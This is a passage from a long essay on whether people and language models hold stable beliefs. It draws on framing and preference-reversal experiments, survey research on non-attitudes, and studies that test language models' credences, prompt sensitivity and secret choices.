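Both models that had trained on questions answered questions almost perfectly. So the last model could supply nearly every fact when asked, but fewer than one in five when completing a biography. Howe and Wingate think the two forms competed for limited space in the network, and that questions won because they leave less doubt about what should come next.

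Howe and Wingate deliberately filled very small models to capacity, and most of their results come from a single training run per setting. They acknowledge that the effect may disappear in larger models. Their results show that training to predict text doesn't guarantee that a model will store a fact in one place, but they don't show how many copies of a fact a current chatbot stores.

### Lost keys and spare copies

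A fact can be unavailable for a task for two reasons. There may be only one record of it, which the task doesn't lead to, or there may be several records, and the task relies on one that is missing or out of date. Calderon's models seem to have the first problem, and if Bendana and Mandelbaum are right about redundant storage, people have the second.

Corrections could help to show whether a model has one record or two. Suppose researchers trained a model, using only biographies, to write that an invented woman had moved from Leeds to York, and then asked it where she lived. If it answered York, that would suggest that biographies and questions draw on one record. If it answered Leeds but wrote York when continuing a biography, it would probably have two. The equivalent experiment on people is harder to interpret, because people who hear a correction may think about what it implies, and nobody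 can stop their memories from changing while they do.

Some of the lapses differ more clearly in their causes. Egan's friend knew all the relevant facts about electricity and could have stated any of them at once, but was busy with a plan, and nothing drew attention to them. In Howe and Wingate's biography test, the prompt pointed directly to the missing fact, and the small model failed because of how training had divided up its weights. A reminder would have prevented the friend's mistake, but it isn't clear what reminder, short of the answer itself, would have helped the model.

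Reasoning aloud can help with both kinds of lapse, as long as it brings up the right information. It helps people as Watson's patience helped him, by making them attend to one thing after another. A model that writes out its reasoning adds each step to its prompt, where later steps can use it. If a question depends on two facts that the model learned separately, writing down the first means it no longer has to find both at once.

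It can even work around a one-way memory. Jack could go through the names of people he has met in the building and ask himself where each of them lives, until "Beatrice Ogden" gave him "23-H". A model could do the same by listing candidates and checking them, since each check uses the memory in the direction that works. But the right name has to be on the list, and with too many candidates the method becomes as slow as searching an ordinary phone book for a number.

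A person also has to start reasoning, which they may not do if nothing seems wrong. People who say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark would realize it was Noah if they stopped to check, but the question sounds like one they can already answer. A model instructed to reason before every reply doesn't have to notice a problem first, so it may have an advantage here.

People are more likely than a standard language model to retain a connection between beliefs once they have made it. A man who works out that his beliefs about Princeton conflict can look at a real map, and he will probably remember the result the next time he takes the train. A standard language model that connects two facts in one conversation has to make the connection again in the next. In Elga and Rayo's account, each new insight spreads to every row of a thinker's table at once. Egan objects that this is far too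 demanding for people, whose insights are often available only in the situation where they had them.

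## Answers that change with the wording

Lucille could answer one question about the von Trapp children but not another, although the same fact settled both. People also give different answers to the same question when the wording changes. Invariance means giving the same answer to two descriptions of the same question, and Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call it a criterion of rational choice. To use it as a test of belief, a researcher has to be sure that the two descriptions ask the same thing and that the answers express what people believe, but much of the best-known evidence is about what people want.

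### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. They chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

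| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups had the same two programmes to choose from. Each student saw only one wording, so none of them gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, at least 50% of the students (72 minus 22) would have taken the certain outcome in one wording and the gamble in the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same shift, but smaller.

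Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, which says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people then seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain outcome. Losing 400 seems more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble. This explanation is entirely about preference. The story states the probabilities, and the explanation doesn't require the two groups to believe different things about the disease.

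Kahneman and Tversky had found a similar reversal with money in 1979, when they gave two groups different versions of a question that Bini and colleagues describe. In the first version, someone who has just been given 1,000 dollars chooses between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing. In the second, someone who has just been given 2,000 dollars chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a total of 1,500 dollars for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but most people who got the first version took the certain money, and most who got the second gambled.

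In another of the 1981 problems, 150 people made two decisions on one page. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, and 73% of people chose that pair. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to a different group of 86 people, all of them chose the better one. The first group had the information they needed but didn't combine it, much as Lewis didn't combine his beliefs about Princeton.

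It is sometimes hard to tell whether the fault is in the preference or the belief. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people imagined a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who survived would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose before the game began. 74% chose the $30. Other people chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which is the same choice because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and only 42% chose the $30. The first group may have known the real odds and still liked the word "certain", or they may have lost track of the odds and mistakenly believed they had a better than 25% chance of getting the $30.

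People showed a clearer failure in belief on the earlier question about men who had had heart attacks, where they broke the conjunction rule far more often when giving percentages than when giving numbers out of 100. Some models in *OptimismBench* are another example. They gave chances of success and failure that added up to more than 100%, although either figure should determine the other.

### Preferring one bet and putting a higher price on the other

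Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates in total. The students chose between paired bets and later put a price on each bet separately. In every pair, one bet was more likely to win and the other had a bigger prize. In a pair that Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe, the safer bet had a 97% chance of winning $4 and a 3% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 31% chance of winning $16 and a 69% chance of losing $1.50. The two bets were worth about the same on average, $3.85 and $3.93. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the long shot.

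Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed one student about this for half an hour. His long shot had 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. His safer bet had 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. Each bet was worth about 385 points on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that he chose the safer bet all three times. He also bid for each bet three times, offering 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot and 400 every time for the safer bet, which was the most he could win from it. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

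This student's answers hardly varied within either format, but they contradicted each other across formats every time. Random noise, which may explain many incoherent probability judgments, doesn't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone setting a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downward for the bet's other features. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the big prize has less influence. They add that "one need not call this behavior irrational". In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report that they later repeated the experiment in Las Vegas and found reversals even with bets that lose money on average.

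The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected preference reversals to disappear under tighter controls, including real payments, but the reversals persisted in their 1979 experiments. They reported that payment made reversals more common, though others have since questioned the measure behind that comparison. According to Collins and James (2015), Grether and James Cox managed to make reversals less frequent only in 1996. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Grether and Cox studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them.

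Here too the experimenters stated the probabilities. The student knew that his safer bet would win 35 times in 36, and presumably knew it both when he chose and when he bid, so it would be a mistake to cite him as evidence that people lack stable beliefs. Someone defending belief in language models would make the same mistake by citing the disease problem in response to a model's unstable probabilities.

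Models also seem to perform differently on questions about preference than on questions about belief. Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on six questions about preference, and newer or larger models gave more of the typical human answers. Claude 2 gave one such answer, Claude 3 Haiku three and Claude 3 Opus four. On questions about belief, newer and larger models gave more of the correct answers. Bini and colleagues suspect that human raters pass on human attitudes to risk during fine-tuning, while more data and computing power help with the statistics. This explanation is a conjecture and the models are old, but the difference is a reason to treat the two kinds of failure separately.

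### What a speaker's wording reveals

A doctor can tell a patient that 80% of people survive at least five years after a treatment, or that 20% die within five years. Patients are more willing to have the treatment when they hear the survival rate. This looks like a failure of invariance, because each statement follows from the other.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, object that people can respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions without being irrational. Patients hear about survival in a sentence that someone picked, and they can learn something from the choice of wording. Responding differently is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

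In one experiment, some people had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. Everyone rolled six times and described the result. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of people whose die had one black side said how often it had landed on black, compared with 36% of people whose die had five. People tend to mention what there is more of than they expected.

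A listener can use the speaker's choice of wording to infer which kind of die was rolled. Suppose she hasn't seen the die, thinks the two kinds equally likely, and hears "it came up black three times out of six". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the die has only one black side is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she had heard "white three times out of six", it would have been 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. She should therefore draw different conclusions from the two sentences, even though they describe the same six rolls.

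Listeners seem to pick this up. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one and asked them to pour water from one to the other. They then asked some people to put a half-full cup on the table and others to put a half-empty one. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. The participants didn't know that the experimenters were testing how they understood the phrase.

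The doctor's patient may be reasoning the same way. Mentioning the death rate suggests that it is higher than usual, so a patient who doesn't know the usual rate has some reason to think worse of the treatment. Wording can also convey a speaker's general opinion. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which people read about either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one. Both teams had the same proportion of successful projects, but people were much more likely to report the brilliant team's figure as a success rate.

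It is less clear whether this excuses the answers to the disease problem, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know. In a preliminary study, they described both programmes in full and asked people which they preferred and how they would present them to a committee. 81% of those who preferred the certain outcome described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So "200 people will be saved" is slight evidence that the speaker prefers that programme. But most people described the gamble with one positive and one negative outcome, whichever programme they preferred, so the study doesn't show what a listener should infer from the all-positive and all-negative versions used in 1981. A hint about a stranger's preference also seems unlikely to justify such a large change in people's own preferences.

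A listener may also take two seemingly equivalent sentences to mean different things. Someone could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which doesn't imply that 400 will die. *On glasses half full or half empty* argues that nobody can judge whether a choice is rational before establishing how the person reasonably understood the options. Experimenters could at least reduce the information their choice of wording conveys by letting respondents watch them toss a coin to make it.

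A language model learns from text written by people who choose their words in this way. If it learned those habits well, it should treat "20% die" as slightly worse news than "80% survive", and a test that required identical answers would penalise it for correctly picking up what the wording implies. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity for any change in a model's output caused by a change to the prompt that shouldn't matter. Some of these changes are faults, as when Jev, the decision model, got certain scenarios right or wrong depending on which option came first. But researchers who count every change as a fault will overstate how unstable models are.

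### Sixteen questions about one patient

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offers a way to investigate prompt sensitivity without assuming that each answer directly states a belief. In the medical part of the study, a model might read about a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure. One prompt asks for the probability that he has chronic kidney disease, a second for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a third for the range that contains the probability. The other thirteen prompts ask for decisions. One asks simply whether to screen him, and the other twelve come in matched sets of three, such as this one:

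| Format | Instruction | Act if the probability p satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen him if the probability is at least 33.3% | p ≥ 1/3 |
| Error costs | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one | 2p ≥ 1 − p |
| Bet | Gain two points if he has the disease, lose one if he doesn't | 2p − (1 − p) ≥ 0 |

The second and third conditions reduce to the first with a little algebra. The other sets use ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 such prompts for each patient, game of Werewolf and social science experiment in the study.

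They then assumed that the model has one hidden credence for each case, which its answers express imperfectly. The number it states should scatter around that credence. For each type of decision, they estimated the credence at which the model is as likely to act as not, and how sharply it switches. Written with odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), the rule is:

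odds of acting = (odds given by the credence ÷ odds at the switching point)ᵇ

Here b measures how sharply the model switches. If the switching point is 1/3 and b is 4, the model acts half the time at a credence of 1/3, 94% of the time at 0.5 and 6% of the time at 0.2. The formula can't describe a model that becomes less willing to screen patients as it becomes more confident that they are ill. Smolin and Wilder need that restriction because a flexible enough formula could turn a single number into any behaviour.

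They fitted the formula on most of the cases and tested it on the rest. They inferred the hidden credence from a model's three probability reports about a new patient, then predicted all thirteen decisions. They also predicted the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which is how often the predictions correctly rank a pair of cases, such as a patient the model screened and one it didn't. This is the score of 0.8 to 0.95 mentioned earlier for the most capable models. They also used R-squared, which measures how much better the predictions are than always guessing the average answer, where 0% means no better and 100% means perfect. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 60% and 90% on this measure.

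Weaker models scored much lower on both. Smolin and Wilder counted only the cases in which a model answered all 16 prompts in a readable form. This excluded 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf games, so that model's scores may be too high.

For the strongest models, the formula also worked on formats and subjects it hadn't been fitted to. After fitting it to thresholds and error costs in medicine and Werewolf, for example, Smolin and Wilder could predict bets on social science experiments. Allowing each case two hidden numbers, or a more flexible relation between credence and action, brought no detectable improvement. The model's plain statement of a probability was nearly as useful as everything else combined, and for the best models it supplied over 90% of the predictive performance.

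### An unstable credence or an unreliable translation

The weaker models showed framing effects, with different switching points for equivalent instructions. They often needed more confidence to act when acting meant placing a bet. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a reason. Information leakage is another possible reason, since people who offer bets often know something, and a cautious person might want better odds for that reason alone. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose switching points Smolin and Wilder plot, had credences closest to the instructed thresholds.

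Suppose a weaker model ignores the stated odds a little and accepts a two-to-one bet only at a credence above 0.5. With invented credences for three patients, it would answer like this:

| Credence that the patient is ill | Told to screen at 33.3% | Offered a bet at two to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Don't screen | Decline |
| 0.4 | Screen | Decline |
| 0.6 | Screen | Accept |

Although the model's answers about the second patient conflict, we can predict all six answers from the three credences once we know how it treats bets, so it has stable credences that it translates into answers differently in each format. Now suppose that it accepted the bet on the first patient and declined it on the third. The screening decisions would imply that the third patient is at greater risk than the first, and the bets would imply the opposite. No single set of credences fits both columns, so these answers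 would give us no reason to think that the model had stable credences.

Both models fail a simple test of whether answers stay the same when the wording changes. Smolin and Wilder's test distinguishes between them, and its results suggest that weaker models often have the milder fault. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even those models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. That seems a bit generous, because the weaker models' behaviour was also harder to predict. The weaker models probably have some of both faults.

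The student with the two bets was steady within each format, like the model in the table, but his preferences changed order between formats. He ranked the safer bet higher when choosing and the long shot higher when bidding, and no single number for how much he valued each bet could produce both rankings. Mellers and colleagues point out that prices and choices have to agree only if people combine probabilities and prizes by the same rule in both tasks. The student could have had stable beliefs about the odds and stable feelings about the prizes, and still have combined them differently in each task. In Smolin and Wilder's design, every patient or game in a given format has the same payoffs, so a model could do very well on their test and still put a higher price on a bet it wouldn't choose.

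### When the model thinks again

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked whether a model's credence exists before it starts reasoning. They took 30 cases from each subject and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times without naming a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, this time asking for a probability. This gave 25 answers per case, or 750 for each model in each subject.

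About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning. The other half remained even when the reasoning was identical. Reports also predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different attempts at the same case. Reports usually had some predictive power even across different attempts, so the attempts tended to have similar credences. The credence seems to come partly from training and partly from what the model works out on the spot.

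If a researcher tests invariance in separate conversations and a model answers 60% in one and 50% in the other, the wording may have changed its answer, or the model may just have reasoned its way to a different view. To distinguish these, the researcher can repeat each wording several times, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their student, and check whether answers vary more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

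### The same test for people

Smolin and Wilder tested no people, so a fair comparison would need a human version of their test. A doctor answering 16 questions about each of 500 patients would have to give 8,000 answers. She would remember some of her earlier answers and might repeat them to avoid contradicting herself, whereas a model can answer each question without seeing the others. Researchers could avoid this by giving each question to a different doctor, just as separate groups answered the different versions of the disease problem, but then they couldn't infer any one person's credence. A reasonable compromise might be to give each doctor fewer cases, spread over several weeks.

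Even a perfect score needn't persuade a sceptic. A spreadsheet could calculate the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and medical history, with a formula for each of the 16 questions. One hidden number would predict all its answers, with a concordance of 1, but hardly anyone would say the spreadsheet believed the patient was ill. Wilder agrees that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He wants the predictability to come from the system acting roughly as a rational agent with those beliefs would.

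The spreadsheet meets that standard too, at least for kidneys. The obvious difference is that the same language model also handles Werewolf and social science, and nobody wrote it a formula for either. An interpretivist may think this range is a large part of what separates a believer from a spreadsheet. Someone who thinks belief requires the right kind of internal state will want to know what the hidden number corresponds to inside the model, which these 16 answers can't show.

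## Opinions made up when the question is asked

The tests so far mostly compare one answer with another. A researcher can also ask whether the respondent had any opinion before hearing the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that, on many political issues, a large part of the American public had no opinion.

Interviewers asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Party loyalty was much more stable than any opinion about policy. The least stable answers were about whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private businessmen.

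People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 as well as their answers in 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse thought the only believable explanation was that some people had a fixed view and the rest answered as if at random. He called the second group's answers non-attitudes.

He tested the idea on the question about power and housing. If he was right, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews belonged to the random group, and their second answer would not predict their third (a correlation of 0). The people who hadn't changed sides would include both people with fixed views and people who had picked the same side twice by chance, and he predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. He concluded that fewer than one American in five had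 a real opinion on the question.

Converse drew this conclusion one issue at a time. A person might have firm views about race and none about foreign aid, and which issues people had views on varied from person to person. Wason's students at least argued for their choice of cards. We have much less reason to credit a belief to someone who agrees with a sentence about electric power and doesn't think about it again until the next interview.

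### Opinions about laws that don't exist

George Bishop and three colleagues reported in 1980 that about a third of the people they surveyed gave an opinion on repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had invented. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion or had thought about the matter, fewer than one in ten gave one. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) tested three invented issues and concluded that people answer largely because of pressure from the interview, which depends on how the interviewer asks the question and handles "don't know" responses. Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion* describes a later survey in which 22% to 25% of people took a side on repealing a fictitious "1995 Social Security Reform Act".

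People who give an opinion about a fictitious law can't have had one beforehand, but their answers aren't necessarily random. According to *Fictitious issues revisited*, they work out what the question probably means and then answer from their party loyalties and whatever politicians are currently arguing about. Knowing more about politics made people slightly less likely to give an opinion. Being interested in politics made them more likely to give one, and this effect was larger, especially when the interviewer had just asked about their interest. Perhaps people who have just said they follow politics closely find it awkward to admit that they haven't heard of a law.

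People can also make up opinions about real laws. Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, ran experiments on the USA Patriot Act because they worried that pollsters "could end up manufacturing, rather than measuring, public opinion" on subjects people know little about.

### Three explanations of unstable answers

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people have stable political opinions, and that the survey questions measure them badly. The statement about "things like electric power and housing" names two industries and doesn't specify what else it covers, so a person with a settled view could reasonably agree one year and disagree another. Achen blamed the questions because, he reported, people's answers varied about as much whatever their education or interest in politics.

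John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that people hold a mixture of considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from the few that come to mind. Someone might think that private companies are efficient and also that her electricity bill is far too high. Her answer to an interviewer depends on which of these she thinks of at the time.

All three accounts can produce the same unstable answers. Suppose interviewers repeatedly ask 100 people a yes-or-no question:

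| Account | What the 100 people are like | Same answer in any two interviews | Same answer in ten interviews out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes | 30 have a fixed view and 70 toss a coin | 65 | 30 |
| Measurement error | All have a fixed view, but 23% of their answers come out wrong | 65 | 7 |
| Mixed considerations | All have nine considerations, seven of them on one side, and answer from whichever comes to mind | 65 | 8 |

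Neither two nor three interviews can separate these accounts. A person who answers three times either gives the same answer throughout, so that all three pairs of interviews match, or switches, so that exactly one pair matches. If 65 people match in each pair, the total is 195 matches, which requires 47 or 48 people to have given the same answer throughout. This is true under any of the accounts, so Converse's comparison of people who had changed sides with people who hadn't would give the same result under each.

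Converse's test could also use how strongly his respondents agreed or disagreed. If everyone has an opinion and the answers scatter around it, people who change sides should still show a slight correlation afterwards, since a strong answer is less likely than a weak one to be a slip. As an example of the results on other issues, Converse gives figures of 0.07 and 0.35, where he expected 0 and 0.47. He attributed the difference to a small group who had really changed their minds, but measurement error would also produce this kind of result. His case is therefore strongest for the issue of electric power and housing, which he had picked because he expected it to fit.

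One way to get more answers from each person is to ask many questions about the same subject. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008 by averaging survey items on broad subjects such as the government's role in the economy. The averages grew steadier with every item they added, and could become nearly as steady as party loyalty. Measurement error predicts this because mistakes in different directions cancel out. If each item has a correlation *r* between interviews, and the mistakes are independent, the average of *k* items has a correlation of

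*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the table's example *r* is 0.3, so ten items would give 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81.

Converse could still be right despite this result. If the same 30 people had firm views on all ten items and the other 70 tossed a coin for each, the correlation would also be 0.81, because the 70 would average out near the middle every time while the 30 stayed at the ends. The gain is evidence against a public in which each item interests a different small group, with no connection between one group's views and another's. To tell non-attitudes from measurement error, a researcher would have to look at how the individual averages are distributed. There would be a large group near the middle if many people had no attitudes, whereas nearly everyone would lean one way or the other if the instability came from measurement error.

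To answer the complaint about bad questions, Converse searched the interviews for people who had brought up a subject such as race unprompted, then checked their answers to the standard questions about it. Those answers were much steadier, nearly as steady as party loyalty, so the questions worked well enough for people who cared about the subject. *Belief Systems Today*, a review of research that followed from Converse's, urges political scientists to pay at least as much attention to attitudes held with conviction as to non-attitudes.

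Zaller and Feldman's account and Achen's both predict that people's answers will vary, so the answers alone can't show which is right. In a 1987 study, interviewers asked half of a national sample to discuss what came to mind before answering each question, and the other half to do so just after answering. They repeated this about a month later. Zaller and Feldman reported that people who mentioned points on both sides changed their answers more often. Zaller has since acknowledged that his model leaves out some people with firmer attitudes, including voters who judge policies by what those policies do for a group, and the small groups of people who follow particular issues.

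### What the previous question does

If people answer from what comes to mind, an earlier question should be able to push their answers in a predictable direction. Measurement error alone gives no reason to expect this. In 1948 interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to cover the news. About twice as many said yes when they had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in. According to *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response* (2023), answers in opinion research usually move towards whatever the context suggests.

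Small differences in wording matter too. Surveys since the 1940s have found that many more people will decline to "allow" a speech than will agree to "forbid" it, although not allowing something and forbidding it come to the same thing. (The framing effects described earlier are close relatives of this.)

In a 2024 study, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested language models for such habits by changing survey questions in ways known to sway people, such as swapping "allow" and "forbid". The models generally didn't respond as people do, especially those fine-tuned on human ratings. Typing errors in the questions, which people mostly ignore, also changed the models' answers. Around the same time, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave dozens of models a questionnaire from the US Census Bureau. Much of what the models chose depended on the order and labels of the options. For example, they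 tended to prefer whichever option was marked "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers were spread almost evenly, much like those of Converse's random group.

Those models are now old. In 2025 Jens Rupprecht and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to nine newer ones and found that all of them favoured the last option on the list. Larger models were generally steadier, but rephrasing a question still changed their answers. Someone who picks an option because of its position isn't applying a view about the subject, whereas the people who took sides on the Public Affairs Act mostly seem to have been applying views they already had. A model could be doing either, and shuffling the options is an easy way to find out which.

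### A sum she has never done before

Suppose someone asks a woman whether 245 + 382 is 627. She has never seen this sum, so she adds the numbers up and says yes. In 1994, Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, which a person already has but isn't thinking about, from dispositions to believe, which are only readiness to form a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates dispositional belief with Harry, who finds plaid ties hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. Before she did the sum, the woman had only a disposition to believe the answer. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry *Belief* lists this sum among the endless things we could come to believe.

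People seem to believe things they have never considered, so we can't use prior consideration to separate the beliefs they already had from opinions made up when the question is asked. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) gives the example of Cynthia, who knows there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, and fewer than 101, though she has never thought about either number. Philosophers have suggested that she believes whatever she could swiftly derive from what she has stored. But anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can swiftly derive that 112 isn't divisible by 3, and hardly anyone believes that before adding its digits. The Stanford entry notes that swiftness comes in degrees, so this rule gives no sharp boundary. *Representational Realism and the Problem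 of Tacit Belief* doubts that experiments could find one either, since a slow answer about beer might only mean that the sentence took a while to read.

An answer composed on the spot can still report a belief that the respondent has just formed. Once the woman has done the sum, she believes the result and would use it to check a bill. But her answer isn't evidence that she believed it that morning. Asking her again wouldn't help, because she would say 627 in 1956, 1958 and 1960 even if she forgot the result each time and worked it out again. Some of Converse's steady respondents may likewise have derived the same answer from the same principles at each interview.

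A man who distrusts the government might hear "Public Affairs Act", guess that it created more officials and say that Congress should repeal it. He had the distrust before the interview. He now has a belief about the Act too if he goes on to bring it up at dinner and sign a petition, but hardly has one if he has forgotten it by the evening. Requiring a belief to exist before the question is therefore too strict, but anyone who treats an answer as evidence of what the respondent believed earlier has to show that the belief already existed.

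Nick Chater, who helped develop the sampling account of probability judgments, thinks this can never be shown. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) he argues that people have no stored beliefs to report, and that the mind improvises each thought when it needs one. He compares this with vision. We seem to see a whole room in detail, but the eye picks up fine detail only where it is pointing. The room seems complete because we look at any part of it we wonder about. In the same way, he thinks, our opinions seem to have been there all along because we produce one whenever we ask ourselves for one.

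Chater has to explain why people are as consistent as they are. A man who gives the same closing time for a shop every day isn't making it up in the way that someone makes up a view on a fictitious law. Chater answers that we improvise from traces of our earlier thoughts. A dispositionalist could accept this and reply that having a trace that yields "six o'clock" whenever the closing time matters is enough to believe that the shop closes at six. Chater's claim is a bigger problem for representationalists such as Fodor, who need the belief itself to be stored. The claim is contested, but if it is right, generating answers only when asked doesn't distinguish models from people.

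### A secret choice that was never made

Yifan Luo and colleagues (2026) played a guessing game in which a language model had to keep a secret concept in mind. At various points they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model what the secret was. The answers changed as the game went on, and they took this to mean that the model's internal belief was changing. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, offers the alternative explanation that the model had no belief to change.

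He showed ten numbered options to two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", which his software wrote for them. With fixed weights, a model's state depends entirely on the text it has processed. That text was identical in every run, so no run could contain a choice that differed from the others. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten options.

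The spread alone doesn't show that the models hadn't made a choice, since they might have picked an option and been unable to retrieve it. To rule this out, Shkolnikov ran the same game with instructions telling the models that their secret choice was option 8. When asked later, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability they assigned to the ten answers. When he asked for the number listed beside the option, they got it right in all 160 cases. He also had the software sample a choice and write it into the conversation, and the models then kept to it about 99% of the time. Answers drifted as Luo and colleagues had found, but hardly at all once a choice had been established.

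The models could therefore keep a secret and report it, which makes it much more likely that they had no secret in the original game. Converse's check on people who cared about race uses the same logic. He showed that people who had opinions gave steady answers to his questions, so he could attribute the unsteady answers of others to a lack of opinions.

Shkolnikov's control has a weakness, because the established choice was written in the conversation, where the model could read it. A choice that existed only in the activations might be harder to report. Finding one would require probing or changing the activations, and he accepts that such methods can reveal representations that a later report can't. His results come from two mid-sized models, and a model that reasons privately before it replies could behave differently. If it wrote "I'll take option 3" in its reasoning, it would have made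 a choice, which would last at least until the software deleted that reasoning, as some systems do between turns.

The same method would work for opinions. Researchers could ask a model about an invented law in many separate conversations, some of which already included a view it had given on that law. They could offer "don't know" in half the conversations of each kind. If the model reliably repeated the earlier view but gave scattered answers when there was none, the scatter would suggest that it had no opinion about the law to begin with. If it chose "don't know" whenever it could, it would do better than many of the people who took a side on the Public Affairs Act.

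## Defending choices one never made

Someone who had an opinion before the interview may not recognise it a minute later. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden discovered this using a trick from stage magic.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive woman in each pair. The experimenter, who had been holding up the photographs, then laid both face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, a second photograph, of the other woman, was hidden behind each one. The experimenter slid across the photograph hidden behind the chosen one and covered the chosen one with his sleeve, so the participant picked up a photograph of the woman they had rejected.

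Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps as they happened. They noticed no more than 27% even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two women looked little alike. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. Even counting all of these claims, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

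People explained choices they hadn't made with as much feeling, detail and confidence as choices they had. Some of their reasons fitted only the face they hadn't chosen. One person who had picked a blonde woman, for example, gave dark hair as the reason. Psychologists call this confabulation, or sincerely giving reasons that can't be the real ones. Other reasons fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were now explaining looked solemn.

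Most participants seem to have falsely believed "I chose this one," although preferring one face to another isn't itself a belief. The researchers then used surveys to test whether people can lose track of their opinions about the world in the same way.

### Reversed opinions

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page back, the slip stuck to the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements next to the ratings they had already given. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

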